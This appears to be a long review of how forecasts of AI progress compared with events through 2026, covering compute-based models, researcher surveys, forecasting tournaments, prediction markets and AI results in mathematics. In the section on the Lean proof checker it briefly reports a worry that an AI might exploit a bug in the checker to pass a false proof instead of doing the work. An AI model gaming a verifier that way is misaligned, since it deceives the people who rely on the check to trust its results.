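In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She gave it a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would help to build the rest. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. It also seemed that models could learn programming through training with short horizons. Some evidence favored a later date. New experiments showed that large networks should train on more data than she had assumed, and companies were selling fewer products based on language models than she had expected.

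By November 2023 Cotra's median for AI able to automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 13 years away, in 2036. In *AI Timelines*, the discussion where she gave that figure, Kokotajlo said 4 years and Erdil said 40. In January 2026 she put the chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year at 10 percent. Within weeks she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) about her software forecasts. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, which summarizes another forecaster's dates, also lists Cotra's median of early 2030 for AI that contributes more to AI research than all human researchers do. The milestones differ, but every change was towards an earlier date.

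### How the inputs compared with reality

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, examined the report five and a half years later in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model. Both had come close on spending and on the price of computation. The main error was in the report's assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent, a tripling. Physical computation also grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, so effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7, about three times the factor that Cotra and Davidson had expected. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, also puts the growth at about tenfold a year.

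Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognize objects in photographs. By 2019 the best of these needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 record-holder to do equally well, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years, because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but could not do the same for the computation a transformative model would need. Her argument was reasonable, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and recognizing photographs had become easy. Even a halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain each year. Most of the error therefore came from the study, and about a third came from Cotra's adjustment.

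Davidson's 2023 version allowed AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it, the date became 2030. Cotra's original distribution had given less than a 10 percent chance to AI arriving that early. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had attributed this overconfidence partly to Cotra's report using single fixed values for important growth rates, even though it treated the requirement as very uncertain. A range of possible rates would have given more probability to early dates.

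The corrected date agrees with many current forecasts, but this does not confirm the model. Crox checked growth rates, which are observable. The report was mainly about how much computation transformative AI requires, which is still unknown.

### Does the brain help to date AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected this approach to forecasting entirely in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), using Moravec as one of his examples. He argued that the computation needed for a task depends on the method used, and nobody knew what method would produce general intelligence. The amount that a brain or evolution used is therefore no guide to the amount an AI will need, and averaging several such numbers does not help. Yudkowsky also argued that a median forecast of 2050 was too late. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would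 probably invent better ones first, so AI would come sooner.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* he defended the anchors as a useful way to set limits on the date. Training one enormous model is an expensive, brute-force route to AI. Any cheaper route would bring AI sooner, so the year when brute force becomes affordable is a rough upper limit. This is easier to defend than a median of 2050, but it still assumes that brute force would work, which Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to believe.

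So far AI has improved mainly through more effective compute, as Cotra assumed, and Alexander sees no change of method as large as the ones Yudkowsky had in mind. He says Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. He also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part is estimating how much compute is required, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to discard the anchors and use his own estimate.

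The framework allows very different dates. Kokotajlo recalls changing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet to ones he believed and getting a median of around 2030. With inputs inferred from superforecasters' answers in a 2022 tournament, the model gives only a 20 percent chance by 2050. Yudkowsky was right that the anchors do little to fix a date, but "nothing" is too strong. The medians in the table span 13 factors of ten. Effective compute would take 33 years to cross that range at Cotra's post-2025 growth rate and 13 years if it grew tenfold a year, so the choice of anchor matters a great deal at her rate and much less at the faster one. Tenfold annual growth cannot continue for long, though, because spending would soon reach any realistic ceiling.

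### Aschenbrenner counts from GPT-4

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner based his forecast on the progress between two existing models rather than on the brain. He judged GPT-2 (2019) to be about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) about as able as a smart high-school student. He counted the orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute between them and asked when the next jump of that size would come.

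He estimated that GPT-4's training had used 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude more physical computation than GPT-2's, and that better algorithms had added the equivalent of 1 to 2 more, for a total of 4.5 to 6. Computation and algorithms had each been adding about half an order of magnitude a year. For the four years to the end of 2027, he expected 2 to 3 more from computation and 1 to 3 from algorithms, for a total of 3 to 6. His best guess was about 5, or a factor of 100,000. Extending the two yearly rates over four years gives 4, so his best guess assumed some acceleration. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

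He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", or removing obstacles that prevent a model from using abilities it already has. Early chatbots worked much like a person who has to answer a difficult mathematics question instantly, and who would often fail. A model can give better answers without a larger training run if it is allowed to reason step by step, or if it is given a longer memory, tools such as a web browser, or software that lets it work through a task. Aschenbrenner cited tests by METR in which GPT-4's success rate on a set of tasks rose from 5 percent for the raw model to 20 percent for the released version, and to almost 40 percent with better training and tools. He expected such changes to turn chatbots into something like a remote colleague.

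Unhobbling includes letting models do more computation while answering, which Cotra's model had no input for. Alexander notes that the tasks AI could finish began to lengthen faster around 2024, when developers made this change. But nobody can measure future unhobbling in factors of ten, so this part of Aschenbrenner's forecast was a judgement about which obstacles developers would remove and when. The school comparison also assumes that multiplying effective compute by the same factor produces an equally useful step each time, and one step from preschooler to high-school student is little evidence for that.

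His growth rates have held up well. Nathan Delisle's June 2025 audit found that the predicted pace of effective compute was roughly supported, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend. He had projected half an order of magnitude a year from each source, which makes tenfold annual growth, close to Epoch AI's figure of 10.7. Investment in AI grew even faster than he had projected. He also predicted that models would outpace college graduates in 2025 or 2026. By mid-2026 the best models scored about 83 percent on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, although a benchmark covers only part of a graduate's job.

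AI revenue lagged behind Aschenbrenner's sketch, which had it running at about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The highest estimate in Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation was about $60 billion. Revenue was still growing quickly, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists its explosion first among the year's evidence. Harris also found that models had met the benchmark predictions without the shocking leap in quality that the essay had described.

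The clearest failure was Aschenbrenner's forecast that models anyone can download would fade as American companies kept their best algorithms secret. He wanted the companies' laboratories locked down to protect their lead. By mid-2026, Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were about three to six months behind the best private ones, at a fraction of the price. His case for secrecy depended on a lasting advantage, and a lead of a few months gives a government much less to protect. His forecast holds on a narrow reading, since the most capable models are still private.

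His central prediction, which has a deadline of the end of 2027, is still open. As of mid-2026, no one had shown that an AI could carry out research on its own from start to finish. He also expected the US government to start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. It had not yet done so, although its national security agencies were becoming more involved.

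## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting tournaments

Cotra and Aschenbrenner each based a date on their own judgement of a few inputs. A forecaster can instead combine dates from many people, hoping that individual errors cancel out. AI Impacts has done this in surveys led by Katja Grace in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She wrote to people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences, whether or not they had ever said anything about the future.

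*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered, or 21 percent of those contacted. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In October 2023 AI Impacts expanded the pool from two conferences to six publications and offered everyone $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this rate is normal for so large a survey, and that people with strong opinions had little reason to reply more often because the invitation vaguely described the topic as the future of AI progress. Researchers in industry were only 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. Most such differences between groups had little connection with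 the dates people gave. The main exception was that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents estimated when labour would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, regardless of adoption.

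| Survey | Respondents | All tasks, 10% chance | All tasks, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs and fitted a smooth curve to them. They then averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 10 or 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The resulting year can also be one that few respondents would have chosen.

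Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all tasks moved one year earlier. It then moved another 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

### Tasks and occupations

Nobody knows why the 2023 respondents put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who received the question about occupations had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured more physical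 work, or ignored the instruction to consider feasibility and instead forecast when employers would replace people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes that last mistake when it describes the estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, even though the question explicitly ruled out deployment as a requirement. Respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey and could easily have misread the question too.

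Forecasts also depended on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, and they gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all tasks within 17 years, by 2040. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities, and their answers implied 34 years, or 2057. The 2047 date combines both groups, which Grace and colleagues weighted equally because they did not know which was more accurate. The change between surveys with the same wording is therefore more informative than any single date.

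### Dates for particular tasks

The surveys also covered narrower tasks, for which forecasts are easier to check. The 2023 survey included 39 such tasks, and about 250 people estimated when each would become feasible. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced AI laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, if it chose to.

The combined forecasts gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and that it could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). AI agents can now do both, so these forecasts were about right or slightly too slow. Respondents gave similar odds that AI could produce a song that experienced listeners could not distinguish from a new song by a particular artist. Scoring that forecast properly would require a listening test.

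Respondents expected some harder tasks to take much longer. They thought it would be 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and 19 years before AI could carry out a machine learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. Those forecasts, for 2040 and 2042, are still unresolved. They expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. The task description allowed no further human help, so a strict scorer would need to know how each proof was produced, but the forecast was still far too late. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000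 researchers, the median forecast for the same task was even later, at about 2054.

### The 2022 tournament

AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers have no known skill at forecasting. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared 89 experts with 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasting. From June to October 2022, the participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

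The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
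| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Across four questions, including one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists gave them 24.6 percent. If each question is treated as yes-or-no, the Brier scores are about 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for specialists, both far worse than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50 percent every time.

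Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. One likely reason is that both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists did so by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the specialists 600,000. The superforecasters had expected less change than the specialists in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate.

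Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

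The Institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no consistent relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about risks later in the century. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and specialists gave it 9 percent.

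### The Institute's later panel

In 2025 the Institute started a three-year panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer a new set of questions roughly once a month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An average date from the panel therefore hides both large differences of opinion and the experts' own doubts.

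The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel asked people what share of panelists would eventually choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of events, and the average answer was 23 percent. The Institute first described this as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. That was wrong, because someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 percent of panelists to call it rapid. Readers pointed out the error in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the Institute corrected both the post and the report.

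In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's year-end median and close to the other two, with more than seven months to go. Todd, a panelist, had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

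The panelists seem to have erred by assuming that growth would continue at about its past rate. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025. Todd's forecast implies doubling about every four months. The panelists may also have started from an outdated record, since METR can only publish a result some time after a model exists.

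The panel also underestimated growth on other measures. Todd forecast that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of difficult programming-contest problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above every group's average, but AI scored 53 percent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Most of the panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared.

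By 2026 the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. Their median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, again assuming that most of the panel will eventually agree that AGI exists. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had, though by less than half a level on a ten-level scale.

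### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and update it at any time, so its medians respond to news faster than survey results do. The easier of its two long-running questions on general AI is about a "weakly general" system, a single AI that can hold a convincing conversation, do well on school mathematics and learn a difficult video game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community had forecast in early 2020. By December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* had moved later, to December 2026.

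Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, answer questions in many specialist fields and assemble a model car with a robot body. The median forecast moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to July 2032 by August 2025, when forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of such a system by November 2027 and a 75 percent chance by December 2041. The review of forecasting methods from early 2026 still put prediction markets' central estimates in the 2030s. Because the Metaculus question requires a robot, its forecast date is a poor guide to when AI that does only office work or research will arrive.

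Individual forecasters changed their dates in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts by researchers who had published at least two dates. Most moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025, and several moved to later ones during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. According to the article, forecasters who use evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of their next change. The 25-year shift on the weakly general question looks predictable in this way, as if people kept responding too little to each new result. The reversals since 2025 are harder to interpret, because they could equally come from people responding too much to the latest models.

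### Predictions for the year ahead

None of these AGI forecasts can receive a final score yet, but one-year predictions can. The investor Nathan Benaich ends each State of AI Report (2026) with about ten of them, and he and his colleagues grade them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48 percent success rate, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Only two of the ten predictions made in 2025 were full hits, an unusually poor result.

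A success rate near one half is better than it sounds, because most of the predictions were of specific and fairly unlikely events, such as a particular company deal. Accuracy was highest for predictions about what AI companies would build and sell, at 75 percent with half credit, and lowest for investment and geopolitics, at 38 percent each. Many of the missed predictions came true later. A 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an open part of the trade war between the US and China came true in about 2022. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year also came true late.

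These forecasters therefore erred mostly by predicting events too early, while the surveys and the panel predicted them too late. Much of the difference comes from the format, because a prediction that something will happen within a year can fail only if the event comes late or never comes. Forecasters were not penalized for events they failed to predict, so their record is little evidence of whether they underestimated AI.

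The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), objects that the prediction comes with no definition of AGI. Benaich's team will have to choose a definition when it grades the prediction, after seeing what happened.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

One possible cause is that forecasters begin with a base rate, meaning how often or how quickly similar things have happened before, and depart from it only for a good reason. This habit usually serves them well, but it produces cautious forecasts because most years bring no revolution in any given field. The superforecasters' results in 2022 fit this explanation, because they did worse than the specialists on AI and better on climate technology. But base rates cannot be the whole cause, since the superforecasters were too optimistic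 about hydrogen and carbon capture. Extending the current trend, which is itself a kind of base rate, would also have matched or beaten their forecasts. In a field that changes quickly, the past speed of change is a better starting point than the assumption that little will change.

Another possible cause is that people did not know how fast AI was already improving. The 2022 specialists gave the AI results that occurred two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Epoch AI examined a survey of forecasts for 2025. The typical participant was a junior AI professional who expected human-level AI by 2040, and the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, some well-informed participants in that survey had expected too much progress. Kokotajlo overestimated progress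 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. However, scores on the hacking test Cybench rose faster than the combined forecast, and participants underestimated AI revenue.

Working in AI was not enough to forecast its progress accurately, though. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys publish at the field's best conferences, yet they predicted that a famous mathematical problem would be solved decades later than it was. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so the researchers may have known their own specialties much better than the overall trend.

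Cotra must have known the data, since she works at METR, which measures the trend in the length of tasks AI can finish. In January 2026 the best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours, and the average growth rate since 2019 implied that this length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she wrote that her month-old software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Todd also knew the data. He says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older rate, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. He had also misread benchmark scores, treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a small step when it was a doubling, comparable to a later rise from 10 to 20 percent.

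Unfamiliarity therefore explains some of the errors of 2022 but few of the later ones. The better-informed forecasters knew the trend was steep but extended it too slowly, giving too much weight to the years before 2024. This form of anchoring on base rates also fits the panel's forecast of task lengths. It fits the accurate benchmark forecasts for 2025 less well, because progress had already sped up by then. Weighting the earlier years heavily was not clearly a mistake at the time, since a recent acceleration in a noisy series often turns out to be temporary. If this one had been, Todd's compromise would have been too fast.

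## Forecasts about mathematics, from school contests to the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasts about mathematics are easier to score than those in most fields, because contest answers and proofs are either correct or not. They cover everything from school exercises to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly AI would progress to harder problems.

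### Contest problems

In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest to forecast the best AI scores on four benchmarks, including the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, on which the best model then scored 7 percent. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025, and they expected about 52 percent on MATH in 2025. This seemed wild to Steinhardt, who was not sure that the top of his own range would have reached 50 percent, but he assumed that the forecasters knew better. A Google model scored 50.3 percent by the first deadline, in June 2022, far into the upper tail of their distribution for that year. The forecasters were also too confident, since two of the four results fell outside their 90 percent intervals.

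The International Mathematical Olympiad is much harder. It gives the world's best school students nine hours to solve six problems. Around the start of 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky, bet against him on when an AI would win a gold medal. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's probability for 2025 as below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 16 percent. Christiano had started below 4 percent and raised his figure after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs, as he explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and specialists put it at 8.6 percent.

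In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The bet had nearly used the rules of an existing challenge, which would have excluded this result because they required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the Olympiad. OpenAI had not released its model at all. Yudkowsky had objected to that rule in advance, and Christiano later said that the bet should depend on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, though he too had thought the event unlikely.

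Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of new problems by mathematicians, many at research level, with answers that a program can check. Manifold traders at one point gave a 63 percent chance that a model would score above 40 percent before 2026, and a 24 percent chance that one would score above 80 percent during 2025. At another point they gave the higher score a 2 percent chance. The best models finished 2025 at about 40 percent, close to the first threshold and far below the second. Some forecasters overestimated progress on this benchmark, unlike on the others.

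### A bet on research papers

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would still be unable to write first-rate mathematics papers by itself in 2030. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the papers must be in number theory and as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal. The AI gets no detailed guidance and at most $100,000 of computation per paper, and Litt is the judge. Litt offered odds of 3 to 1, which made sense for him only if he put the AI's chance of success below 25 percent. Traders on the prediction market Manifold have put it at 63 percent.

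Litt has since changed his mind in stages. After the Olympiad result in July 2025, in remarks quoted by Willison (2025), he said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants have about an hour and a half for each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, he compared the open problems that AI had solved so far to easy or middling Olympiad problems. Soon afterwards, a group of mathematicians called First Proof gave AI companies one week to prove ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from papers the group had not yet released. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's six, more than Litt had expected. In a February statement reprinted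 in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote that he now expected to lose the bet. In August he told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that human expertise in mathematics might be lost entirely.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters: 50% on MATH by June 2022 | under 5% | Yes | above 0.90 |
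| Superforecasters: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | Yes | 0.95 |
| Specialists: the same | 8.6% | Yes | 0.84 |
| Christiano: the same | under 8% | Yes | above 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky: the same | over 16% | Yes | below 0.71 |
| Manifold: above 40% on FrontierMath before 2026 | 63% | Very close | 0.14 if yes, 0.40 if no |
| Manifold: above 80% on FrontierMath in 2025 | 24%, 2% | No | 0.06, 0.0004 |
| Litt: *Annals*-quality papers by 2030 | under 25% | Open | above 0.56 if yes, below 0.06 if no |
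| Manifold: the same | 63% | Open | 0.14 if yes, 0.40 if no |

The five bad scores at the top are correlated, since four concern the same event and all five come from forecasts made in 2021 and 2022, before language models had learned to reason step by step at length.

### How Lean checks a proof

In 2026 AI began to produce proofs faster than specialists could read them, and mathematicians increasingly relied on Lean, a programming language for writing and checking mathematics. An ordinary published proof skips steps that a specialist can fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof justifies every step from the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. It has so many steps that a computer normally has to check them. In Lean the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the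 kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a burst of discoveries of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI would exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers recommend running several independently written checkers on the same proof. Breitner built one called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound.

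A more common problem is that the code proves something other than what readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. According to a passage from the blog quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems had such code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a lesser corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

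When the code states the right theorem, the record is very good. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Those failures included three of OpenAI's October papers, because of a sign error.

### The results of 2026

At the end of 2025, AI was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions.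 The conjecture was that any map built from polynomials that meets a simple condition can be reversed by another such map. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

The first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved concerned the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its AI had shown how a smooth flow, driven by an outside force, can break down, and had written out the full result in Lean. People contributed much to the surrounding ideas. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he had made with Levent Alpöge, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The announcement led to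 a public controversy about credit.

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch cites press reports that OpenAI's work cost around $15 million. That is about $21,000 per paper if it covered all 722 papers, well under the limit in Besiroglu's bet, but about 150 times the limit if it covered only the Navier-Stokes result.

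In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the conjecture concerns polynomials that take n yes-or-no inputs and return a number between 0 and 1. If the output varies enough as the inputs change, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it, and the guaranteed influence shrinks no faster than a power of the polynomial's degree. The result rules out a class of large quantum speedups on random data that most experts had not believed in. The company's research system, which used an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate, and specialists have since read and understood it.

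The number of primes up to n is roughly what it would be if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. The Riemann hypothesis is that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of n. Equivalently, certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that these zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. In August 2026 Anthropic published a partial result that its AI, Claude, had found while trying to prove the whole hypothesis, and by October AI had reduced this bound to 3/8.

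Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had guided the approach, but he describes Claude as far ahead of him by the end. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that it would fill more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, had accepted the proof. The checks also confirmed that the code proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Specialists had examined that version carefully, so a misstated theorem is very unlikely. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean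 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 files that passed. A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the release, and an outside mathematician's checks confirmed it too. Aaronson still expects people to need years to explain the ideas in their own terms.

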